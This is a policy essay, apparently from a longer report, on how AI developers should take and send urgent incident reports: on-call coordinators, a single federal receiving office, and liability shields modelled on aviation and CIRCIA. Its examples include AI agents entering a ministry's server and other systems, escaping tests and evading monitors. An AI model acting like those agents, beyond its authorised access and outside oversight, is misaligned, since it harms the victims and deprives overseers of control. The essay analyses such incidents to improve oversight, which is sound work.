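A government might call a developer to ask whether odd traffic comes from the developer's agents, to pass on a threat, or to demand that it stop a test. A victim might call with only a network address from its logs. The coordinator has to find out quickly whether the address matches anything the developer was running, and then call back.

A coordinator can shorten the detection delay only by taking incoming calls. If Hugging Face had had a phone number for someone at OpenAI who could look up a server, it could have called as soon as it found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, instead of waiting for OpenAI to get in touch. Published accounts don't give the date of that finding, so it is unknown how much time a call would have saved, but it can't have been much more than a week.

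The coordinator also makes sure that the company tells the affected organisation and the authorities about an incident, and that it later updates or retracts what it told them as needed. Someone else can write the report, but the coordinator knows whom to call and notices when nobody has called them.

The coordinator could also handle less formal contact. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes developers voluntarily briefing agencies on a new capability or on early results from their own attempts to make a model misbehave. Officials who know the coordinator from such briefings would more readily trust an emergency call. The coordinator should say at the start of each conversation whether it is a briefing or a report.

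### What the post needs

A coordinator who can only take messages is a slow switchboard. To be useful, the post needs:

- authority to wake any executive, and to have a test or a model stopped without waiting for one
- access to the logs, or to an engineer on shift who has it
- permission to send a first notice before the internal investigation is complete
- at least two alternates with the same powers
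- a telephone number that the authorities have checked, and that still works when the company's own systems are down
- a security clearance for at least one of the contacts, if officials may need to share secrets

The authority to stop things matters most while an incident is still going on. On 30 November 2026 CISA advised organisations facing AI-driven attacks to designate staff authorised to contain them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The same article cites research by Elastic, a security company, in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. A telephone call can't reliably stop an attack that quickly, so NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to build ways of blocking or terminating agents rapidly. The coordinator is more useful for cases that automatic controls miss, such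 as when an outsider sees an agent copying a database but the developer's monitors detect nothing wrong.

Security clearance matters less often. A hospital reporting an intruder has no state secrets to protect, but an intelligence agency that has learned of a plot to steal a model's weights may be unable to explain the threat to someone without clearance. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) suggest giving AI developers more access to the government's vetting programmes and increasing intelligence sharing. Only one of three contacts would need clearance, as long as the other two know how to reach that person.

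### Ports, medicines and India

Outside rail, the closest American precedent is the cybersecurity officer in the Coast Guard's rules for ports and ships. Under 33 CFR 101.620, the owner or operator must designate this officer in writing, by name and title, and explain how the Coast Guard can reach the officer at any time. The officer may hold another job and cover several ships or sites, and may delegate tasks but remains responsible for them. The officer's duties also include overseeing the cybersecurity plan, arranging at least two drills a year, and getting the problems found in those drills fixed.

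European medicines law goes further by giving the contact some power. Under Article 104 of Directive 2001/83/EC, a company that sells a medicine must have a qualified person for drug safety "permanently and continuously at his disposal". This person must live and work in the EU, and runs the system that collects and assesses reports of side effects. A 2012 implementing regulation requires the company to give the qualified person enough authority to influence that system, and to arrange cover for absences. Under European Medicines Agency guidance, regulators should be able to reach the qualified person 24 hours a day.

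Companies have 15 days to report a serious suspected side effect, so the round-the-clock contact is there for urgent questions from regulators, not for meeting the reporting deadline. A regulator who sees an alarming pattern on a Saturday can ask the company about it that day. Australian officials might have wanted to ask OpenAI that kind of question.

India requires much less. In April 2022 CERT-In, the national agency for cyber incidents, directed companies, data centres and government bodies to name a point of contact and keep the details up to date. CERT-In sends its questions and orders to that contact. Organisations must report a cyber incident within six hours of noticing it, but the direction doesn't specify what hours the contact must answer or what powers the contact should have.

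| Post | Reachable when | Powers | Who must report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity officer, US ports and ships | At all hours | Oversees the cybersecurity plan, drills and repairs | The owner or operator |
| Qualified person, EU medicines | 24 hours a day, under official guidance | Enough authority to influence the safety system | The company selling the medicine |
| Point of contact, India | No hours specified | None specified | The organisation |

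In each case the organisation has the legal duty to report, and the named person helps it do so. The medicines rule is the best model for AI in one respect, because it reflects the fact that a contact without influence inside the company is of little use. It is a weaker model in another, because a qualified person mostly deals with side effects that emerge over weeks or months and seldom has to get anything stopped overnight.

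### Whether such posts work

It is too early to tell whether the post works at ports, because the Coast Guard published its rule in January 2025 and gave owners and operators until July 2027 to name their officers. For medicines and for India, no published test seems to show how often regulators reach the coordinator at night, or what difference it makes when they do. The American rail system that sent no reports for 18 months shows that a duty to name a coordinator doesn't guarantee reporting.

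There is more evidence about a related post, the data protection officer. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint one, who acts as a contact for regulators. Twenty-five European data protection authorities surveyed organisations and their officers in 2023 and received more than 17,000 replies. Most officers said they had the skills and resources they needed. The authorities also found organisations that had not appointed an officer when the law required one, and officers who lacked resources, independence or a line to senior management. These answers came mostly from the officers themselves, so they are weak evidence that the post protects people.

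Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) came closer to measuring an effect in *You've Got Vulnerability*. They sent warnings about security flaws by different routes and compared the results with a group that received none. Detailed messages sent directly to the owner's listed contact worked best, leading an additional 11% of contacts to fix the problem, though most still did nothing. This supports the idea that a direct channel helps, but an email about a common software flaw is much easier to ignore than a call from a company whose AI agent has been in the recipient's files.

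A regulator could produce better evidence cheaply by making unannounced test calls. If someone answers 29 test calls in a row, the regulator can be 95% confident that the line works at least 90% of the time, because a line that worked exactly 90% of the time would pass all 29 with a probability of only about 5% (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). At one call a month, testing a single company would take nearly two and a half years. If the regulator called each of the six companies that signed the White House accord once a month and pooled the results, it would take five months, but the result would describe the group and could hide one company that often missed calls.

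Answering the phone is easy, so some test calls should also check whether the coordinator can act. An official could give the address and time of a mock incident and ask which model was involved, or ask for a harmless test run to be stopped. The useful measurements are how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the run and how long until the run stops. Companies would also learn more from the drills that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend if officials or likely victims took part, since a company practising alone can't discover that its phone number for a ministry is out of date.

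### What AI rules require, and what developers offer

None of the AI reporting laws in California, New York or the EU appears to require a developer to name an incident coordinator whom officials can reach at any hour. California's law specifies what an incident report must contain, but doesn't require it to name a contact person. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) doesn't list a contact person among New York's main requirements either. New York does require large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services, which directs them to do so by 1 January 2027. The department could collect emergency phone numbers at registration, but these would help only if developers were required to answer them.

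The EU comes closest to requiring a coordinator. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before releasing a general-purpose model, and the AI Office can contact that representative about compliance. But the representative, which could be a law firm, doesn't have to answer at night or have any control over a running model.

The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code also requires signatories to designate a contact point for copyright holders, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code doesn't require one for a ministry that finds a developer's agent on its server.

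India's rule probably applies to AI developers that have a company or data centre there, since it covers businesses generally. Its list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI systems. But the rule was written with conventional cyberattacks in mind, and calling it an AI coordinator rule would be an exaggeration.

National Law Review's summary of the ten voluntary federal practices mentions no named contact. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that under the accord, each company is to have an internal team that checks whether its controls and monitoring work and fixes any problems. A coordinator would fit naturally on that team. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have developers report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, but Baker Botts' summary of it doesn't mention a contact person. Published summaries of the other bills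 in Congress don't either, though summaries often leave out administrative clauses.

The Super Intelligence Force is still working out how companies should report incidents, according to MeriTalk. Without a new law, it could ask each of the six signatories for the name and phone number of a contact, and give them its own contact in return.

Developers could also commit themselves to keeping a coordinator on call. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and METR notes that the commitments in it are legally binding. If a company included a coordinator in its framework, the state could enforce that commitment.

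Developers now mostly promise to report faster. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would immediately notify affected parties of breaches and send regular updates. He said OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). A coordinator could use OpenAI's internal system for paging staff about severe alerts, but that system doesn't give a foreign ministry anyone to call.

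Meta had published less by November 2025. That month, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no information on a Meta framework for reporting serious incidents and no commitment from the company to notify governments when a model crosses a danger threshold. The institute's survey predates the incidents of 2026, and Meta has since signed the accord.

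### What a coordinator could have changed in 2026

The Medicare case is the best test, because documents released by the Australian parliament show who heard what and when. Information Age's timeline, which draws on them, divides 92 days between the intrusion and the moment Australia's senior cybersecurity officials heard of it:

- *54 days* until OpenAI's security team had documented the incident, by 12 August at the latest
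- *29 days* until OpenAI emailed Services Australia
- *9 days* until the news reached the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the prime minister's office

A coordinator would not have shortened the 54 days, because nobody at OpenAI or in Australia had noticed anything to call about. The 29 days resulted from a decision to finish investigating before giving notice. A coordinator with permission to send an early notice could have removed nearly all of them, but one who needed approval from the people running the investigation would have waited too.

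The last nine days show what happens without a proper channel. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, in an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily sweep and began checking it only on the following Monday. The email described a "security vulnerability", which must have made it look like many others in that inbox. Services Australia had a round-the-clock cybersecurity operations centre, so a telephone call to the right number would probably have reached an analyst straight away. A caller who began by saying that OpenAI's AI agent had got into the agency's server might have got a quicker response.

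Even so, most of the nine days passed after Services Australia had read the email. Better contact details at OpenAI wouldn't have shortened that part of the delay. The Insider reports that Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, complained that incident reports should be timely, comprehensive and correctly addressed, and that OpenAI's was none of these. His complaint is fair, but Services Australia had a similar problem, because it took a week to alert its own government.

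The other cases follow the same division. A coordinator could have shortened only the last nine of the 81 days before the Philadelphia police heard about the false tip. Anthropic struggled to contact one organisation in July, and a coordinator might have done no better if that organisation had no working contact of its own.

The OpenAI staff on call who let the hacking test continue on 27 June were available but had no rule requiring them to stop when in doubt, so the title of coordinator would not have helped them.

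A firm reporting deadline, whoever had to meet it, would have saved most of the time that a coordinator could have saved in these cases. The post itself makes a smaller contribution by getting the message to someone who can act on it and letting outsiders get a message back.

### A name or a desk

Staffing one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If each person is away for six weeks a year on holiday, sick leave and training, the figure rises to about 4.7, which means hiring five. Adding a second seat, so that one person can search the logs while the other stays on the phone, brings the total to ten. At an assumed $250,000 per employee, a one-seat desk costs about $1.25 million a year. That is less than 0.25% of revenue for a company with revenue above $500 million, but more than a small testing firm could afford.

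Named people on call are much cheaper, since they can sleep and do other work, but they will sometimes miss a call. If each can be reached 90% of the time and their absences are independent, the chance that three contacts all miss a call is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The table compares this with a case in which a shared outage, such as a failure of the company's telephone system, also cuts everyone off 1% of the time.

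| Contacts | All unreachable, independent absences | Hours a year | All unreachable, with a 1% shared outage | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 876 | 10.9% | 955 |
| 2 | 1% | 88 | 2.0% | 174 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9 | 1.1% | 96 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1 | 1.0% | 88 |

With the shared outage, adding a fourth contact reduces the time when nobody can be reached by only eight hours a year. Giving one of the first three a telephone on a different network would reduce it far more. The 90% figure is a guess, and people are harder to reach at night than during the day. If each contact answers only 70% of night calls, all three will miss 2.7% of them.

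Shared failures are more likely during an incident because the incident may have caused them. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke the internal service they were using as a message board. A company whose emergency contacts depend on a chat service that a misbehaving agent can reach may lose those contacts when it needs them. A consultant who runs crisis exercises told Security Magazine that he begins by taking away his clients' email and chat, and that most organisations "completely fall apart at that point". This is one practitioner's impression, and he sells the exercises, but a company can easily run the same test itself.

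With a duty desk, someone is always awake to take a call. But the desk doesn't solve TSA's problem with switchboards, since officials may have to explain everything again after each change of shift. A junior analyst on the night shift may also be reluctant to wake the chief executive. A named person is less likely to need the incident explained again or to hesitate to wake the chief executive, and has a personal reason to care whether the company sends the report.

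It makes sense for a large developer to have both, with the desk answering every call and a named coordinator taking over any that matter. The extra cost should be small, because such companies already have people working overnight to keep their services running. For a smaller company, three people on call would have been enough for every publicly described incident of 2026, since none of those delays was caused by a call missed for an hour at night. The desk would be much more valuable if an attack were still in progress.

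### Objections

The appointment could become a formality, because a company can comply with a bare naming rule by typing a name into a form and forgetting about it. The silent railway in GAO's audit suggests this is a real danger. Test calls would expose a dead number within weeks, but some would need to include a question that only someone with access to the logs can answer, to expose a coordinator who answers promptly but knows nothing.

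A more troubling possibility is that the coordinator becomes a scapegoat. If the legal department tells a coordinator to wait before notifying a ministry, and the delay becomes public a month later, the company can blame the coordinator, who had no power to act. Keeping the legal duty on the company, as the precedents do, only partly protects the coordinator, because the company can still fire them. The coordinator should also be free to send a first notice without anyone's approval, and the company should have to record who overruled the coordinator and when. A coordinator who had that freedom and didn't use it would deserve some of the blame.

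Someone posing as an official could ask a coordinator for logs or for a model to be switched off, and someone posing as a developer could ring a victim and ask for passwords "to check whether our agent used them". Imitating a voice is now easy. The usual defence against impersonation is to hang up and call back on a known number, which is another reason to exchange numbers before an incident. How much checking a request needs should depend on how much harm a false one could do. A coordinator can pause one test for an hour for a stranger with a plausible story, because the pause does almost no harm. The coordinator must confirm who is calling before shutting down a service with millions of users or handing over a transcript that contains working credentials.

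Small firms have a good case against having to run a duty desk, but a weaker one against having to name two or three people. Mitch and colleagues found that successful security regimes match their requirements to a company's level of risk and its capacity to comply. The AI laws already do some of this, since training a model above their thresholds costs more than most small firms could spend. It is harder to exempt a small company that tests frontier models for a large developer, because its staff may be the first to see an agent leave the test environment. Its contract could require it to call the developer's desk, so that it wouldn't need its own.

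The last objection is that nobody in government will be available to take a call at night. In the Australian case somebody was available, but OpenAI didn't have the number. A developer's agents can turn up in any country, and no coordinator can keep a reliable list of every ministry's night line, so each government would have to publish or share one number and pass the message on internally. It would also need to know when to involve other countries. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for deciding when an AI incident should go beyond national authorities.

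How an agency receives reports also affects how long the engineer or coordinator spends making one. CISA prefers organisations to use an online form, which it estimates takes 30 minutes to prepare and complete, but it also accepts email, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). Anyone can file without signing in, but signing in lets them track the report and follow up. This process suits a careful account written the next day, but a developer that doesn't yet know at two in the morning whose server its agent has entered needs a person who can help it find out.

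## Who receives the report, and what follows for the company

An AI developer that reports one serious incident may have to notify ten different bodies, several of which could use the report to fine or sue it. Both problems have workable answers. A single office could take the first call and pass the report on to the others, and the law could bar the report from being used in court while leaving the company liable for what its model did. It is less clear whether any American agency was fit to take that call in late 2026.

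### Twelve notices about one break-in

Suppose that the freight company in the earlier example is Dutch, and that the agent copied its customers' records. The developer is a Californian company with shares listed in New York. The year is 2027, so the New York and Illinois laws have taken effect. Suppose also that the event meets every law's definition, which is a generous assumption.

| Who hears | From whom | On what basis |
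|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Developer | State law |
| New York state | Developer | State law |
| Illinois state | Developer | State law |
| EU AI Office | Developer | AI Act |
| A Dutch national authority | Developer | AI Act, where appropriate |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Developer | Federal law, if the incident is material to investors |
| The freight company | Developer | Voluntary federal practices |
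| NIST's AI centre | Developer | Voluntary federal practices |
| NSA's AI centre | Developer | Voluntary federal practices |
| Super Intelligence Force | Developer | Political demand |
| Dutch data protection authority | Freight company | GDPR |
| Dutch cybersecurity authority | Freight company | NIS2, if it covers the company |

The developer sends ten of the twelve notices. AI and securities laws require at most six of those ten. They don't require the notice to the freight company, which could get a password changed that night.

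Some contracts and some kinds of data would bring further reporting duties. According to *Cyber Reporting Considerations* (Joe, 2025), a contractor must report to the Pentagon within 72 hours when an incident affects its defence systems, and notice is due within 60 days when an incident exposes health records. A contractor that knowingly misses the Pentagon's deadline also risks a fraud claim.

Keeping ten forms consistent is harder than filling them out. When the developer corrected the number of records from 40 to 212, it would have had to send the correction ten times, and any office that missed it would have a report that looked false. A cautious company will have its lawyers compare all the drafts before sending any.

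### One office for the first call

Railways already use a version of the remedy, calling a single federal hotline after accidents. California's SB 53 allows for something similar, because the state can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, though no such rule exists yet.

A single office could also look for connections between events. In November 2026, a Microsoft outage, an emergency closure of US airspace and an attack on several prominent websites happened within days of each other. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* reports that Jay Clayton told Congress the outages were separate and not a coordinated attack, and that legislators from both parties doubted this. An office that received every developer's reports could at least have told the legislators whether any developer had lost control of an agent that week.

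President Trump made a related argument against state AI laws in December 2025, when he ordered the attorney general to challenge them. He said that companies needed one source of approval and could not go to 50, according to *Trump signs order seeking to limit state-level AI regulation via lawsuits*, by Woodhouse, Birnbaum and Lowenkron. Whatever its merits for approvals, which 50 states can't easily decide together, this argument doesn't apply to reports, because a company can send every state a copy of the same notice.

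The office's files would be a target for foreign spies because they would describe unrepaired flaws, exposed passwords and the methods agents had used to escape. A failure of its telephone system would cut off every developer at once. An administration could also suppress a report that embarrassed it or a company it favoured. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that cuts to agencies and susceptibility to outside interests have already undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI. Automatically sending copies to the states with reporting laws would make a report harder to suppress, but each copy would also need protection.

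The US government has set up one shared channel for reporting software flaws that AI models discover. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse managed by the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon, which validates reports and removes duplicates. Its scope would cover the flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in JFrog's software, but not what the agents did with it.

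Sending AI incident reports to a permanent agency would probably be safer than sending them to the White House. According to Lawfare, early efforts to centralise cyber policy in the White House did not produce a lasting coordinator.

### Whether anyone can act on the call

When ransomware hit Costa Rica's government in 2022, the country had a national cybersecurity strategy, a responsible ministry and a response team, but it lacked money, an operational plan and an enforceable reporting duty. The response cost roughly 14 times what the ten affected institutions had together spent on cybersecurity the year before. Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026) takes these findings from a report by the Digital Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body, which also warns that a reporting duty has limited value if the team receiving the reports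 can't act on them.

The office that receives an AI incident report has to act on it as well as log it. When the engineer in the freight example phones at 11 p.m., the person who answers has to be able to judge whether stopping twelve runs has ended the activity. Once the office understands the mechanism, it has to find and warn the contractor's other clients without naming the freight company or teaching anyone else the trick.

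No American candidate looks able to do all of this alone.

| Candidate | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Already takes cyber incident reports and warns other organisations | Has lost staff and has no seat on the White House task force |
| NIST's AI centre | Technical work with developers, and no power to punish them | Part of a standards body, with no obvious night desk |
| NSA's AI centre | Technical skill and long practice with secrets | An intelligence agency, which foreign victims may distrust |
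| Super Intelligence Force | Political weight, and a vice chair who is designing the reporting system | Temporary, and partly led by an enforcement official |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives reports by law and runs a warning centre around the clock | A disaster agency with little experience of AI |

The evidence on CISA's capacity is worrying but thin. A commentator quoted by CPO Magazine says the administration cut roughly a thousand employees who worked on disclosing flaws, briefing companies on threats and coordinating incidents. Geller (2026) reports that experts think the White House's AI task force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure companies without CISA. But the agency is still involved in AI work, since NSA (2026) credits it as a co-author of October's guidance on control incidents.

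Croxton and colleagues preferred NIST for their voluntary reporting hub because it sets standards without enforcing them. They doubted that CISA had the expertise for harms such as algorithmic discrimination or AI help with chemical and biological weapons. Their doubt matters less for an urgent call about an AI agent in someone's server, which is much closer to CISA's ordinary work.

It therefore makes most sense to split the work among three agencies. CISA would answer the phone and send the warnings, NIST's centre would keep a specialist on call to question the developer, and the NSA would handle anything classified. Croxton and colleagues put the cost of their hub at $10–25 million a year. A compulsory system staffed overnight might cost more, but it would serve only a handful of developers.

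### The price of reporting and the price of silence

The state fines for failing to report are small. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from developers above the law's revenue threshold. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million.

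Whether a fine of any size encourages reporting depends on what else the report will cost the company. Let *L* be the expected cost of lawsuits and investigations that follow if the incident comes out, *P* the penalty for having hidden it, and *q* the probability that someone exposes a company that stays silent. Reporting costs *L*, and silence costs *q* × (*L* + *P*) on average. Reporting is cheaper only if

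*q > L / (L + P)*

If *L* is $20 million and *P* is California's $1 million, a purely selfish company reports only when it thinks the chance of exposure is above 95%. That threshold falls to 25% with a $60 million penalty, and to about 3% with the EU's maximum. A $1 million fine is therefore a weak reason to report when doing so could bring a $20 million lawsuit. But real companies also care about their reputation and about doing the right thing, and several reported in 2026 without a clear duty to.

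Whistleblowers raise *q*. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. The protection doesn't cover contractors, such as the people at Irregular who built Anthropic's tests. An employee who knew about the false tip to the Philadelphia police might not have been protected either, because the tip didn't pose a catastrophic danger.

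*L* can include an investigation, as it did for OpenAI, which the EU AI Office investigated after the company submitted a report that, as Fischer and Presta note, it may not have been required to file. An office that wants early notices should be slow to call them insufficient, because if it holds a first report to the standard of a final one, the next company will wait to report until its final version is ready.

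In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, he alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and he cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence. Much of what the public knows about that attack comes from OpenAI's own technical report, so a company's lawyers could fairly conclude that candour increases its legal risk. But the allegation concerns the safeguards, and if Bonta can prove it, a good report after the attack would not be a defence.

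Hacking charges are less likely. Fischer and Presta note that the main federal anti-hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is hard to establish when an agent acted by itself.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating AI developers. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so one of the officials asking companies to report incidents runs an agency that could punish them. The task force also planned a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection that would include the FTC and the Justice Department, according to UA.News' *Trump task force to commission report on AI risks*. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the Justice Department has since set up its own AI task force, which organises criminal and civil cases and is the department's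 main contact for the White House group. A prudent lawyer would therefore assume that prosecutors could see anything a company tells the Super Intelligence Force.

### October's threat and November's relief

In October the task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", as Stan reports. According to MeriTalk, Clayton said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." The threat was weak, because the White House accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* points out.

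On 12 November the task force met again, and this time the news was about leniency. Press accounts disagree about who would benefit:

- Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months, possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. The source is an unnamed official.
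- LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes the relief as leniency for AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.
- Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes it as leniency for companies that suffer attacks in which AI overwhelms their defences.

The administration's statement supports Geller's version. According to Reuters' account of it, in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, Emil Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Separately, the group discussed how critical infrastructure providers could come forward about vulnerabilities and attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Only the second item involves legal relief, and it is for providers such as banks and energy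 companies. Geller also quotes a line about organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which fits a victim much better than the owner of a runaway agent.

The relief is therefore best read as protection for companies that AI attacks. It would help a company like Hugging Face, but it would help OpenAI only if someone else's AI attacked it. The official who spoke to Bloomberg may have had a wider plan in mind, but nothing in Reuters' account of the statement supports one. If this reading is right, the task force didn't reverse its position on developers in November, and the relief does not lower *L* for a developer that reports its own agent.

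Even the victims got less protection than the headlines suggested, because the task force can urge federal agencies to hold back but can't stop a state attorney general, a private plaintiff or a European regulator from acting. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives firmer protection to companies that monitor their networks and share what they learn about threats. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the act was due to expire in December. CSC 2.0 (2026), a successor to a congressional commission on cybersecurity, says that weakened liability protections have already strained trust between industry and government.

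### What aviation gives in return for candour

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the job of collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, on these conditions:

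- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no accident or crime, and didn't show that the pilot was unqualified
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years

The FAA can still record the violation, so the immunity covers the punishment and not the finding.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. That is good evidence that pilots trust the system. This record doesn't show how many crashes the reports prevented, and voluntary reports can't measure how often a problem occurs.

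Croxton and colleagues name the system as a model for AI, but it suits only some incidents. It protects individuals who report near misses, so an engineer who noticed agents using an improvised message board could use something like it. An agent in someone else's database is closer to an accident than a near miss, and a developer whose agents had just broken into a ministry should not be able to claim the same protection.

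The FAA's separate programme for airlines shows how leniency can go wrong. An airline that discloses its own violation can avoid a fine if it stops the violation at once and fixes the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft, then kept flying them for days, and an FAA supervisor allowed it. The FAA later proposed a $10.2 million penalty, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The FAA knew about the aircraft from the disclosure, but the promise of leniency had made it too lax to ground them.

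### Protecting the report without excusing the conduct

People who favour leniency are right that companies disclose less when disclosure hurts them, but their opponents are also right that a company can gain immunity just by reporting an incident, without changing anything. Chris Inglis, when he was National Cyber Director, said that companies that perform badly should face liability, according to Focus Technica's *National Cyber Director*. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up, proposed liability protection only for companies that also had to meet security requirements.

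Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, suggests a similar bargain for software makers. In Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026), he proposes that a company should be liable for a bad outcome if it failed to take basic precautions, but not otherwise. It is hard to decide which precautions are basic. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Coalition Calls For Collective Action As AI Changes The Threat Landscape* calls "reasonable safeguards" a fast-moving target. Nobody has yet settled the list for agents that can break out of a test, so a company couldn't know at the time of an incident whether it was protected from liability.

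An initial report needs legal protection that doesn't depend on who was at fault, and CIRCIA already provides this. Nobody can sue a company merely for filing a required report. Courts can't admit the report, or any draft written solely to prepare it, as evidence, and regulators generally can't base enforcement on information they obtained only through the report. Investigators can still obtain the company's ordinary logs and emails. CIRCIA protects the victims of attacks, but Congress could give AI developers the same protections.

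Without such terms, companies protect themselves. Joe suggests that they consider running two parallel investigations, one directed by lawyers so that its findings stay privileged. That is sensible advice for a client, but the government may then never see the most candid account of an incident.

For AI developers the rule could work like this:

- Nobody may use the initial report, its corrections or its drafts as evidence against the company. Logs, transcripts and ordinary messages stay available.
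- The company pays no penalty for an honest report that it later retracts.
- The receiving office may warn others at once, but may not pass the report to the FTC or to prosecutors.
- The protection lapses if the report is late or knowingly false, or if the company lets the activity continue.
- The penalty for hiding an incident rises with the company's revenue.

Incident reports should have broad confidentiality at first. SB 53 already exempts them from California's public-records law, while letting the state share them with other authorities.

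A company would gain little by putting every damaging fact into its report to keep those facts out of court, because an investigator could still demand the logs. Prosecutors who never see the report may not know which logs to demand, but affected parties would still receive their own notice and could complain to anyone. A public account would also normally follow, so few serious incidents would stay hidden for long.

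If such a rule had applied in Australia in August 2026, OpenAI could have called within a day of finding the Medicare intrusion, and nobody could have quoted the call against it. Investigators could still have asked for the June logs and for an explanation of how a research task on skin medicines ended up in internal files. By waiting about 26 days, OpenAI would have lost the protection and owed a penalty for the delay.
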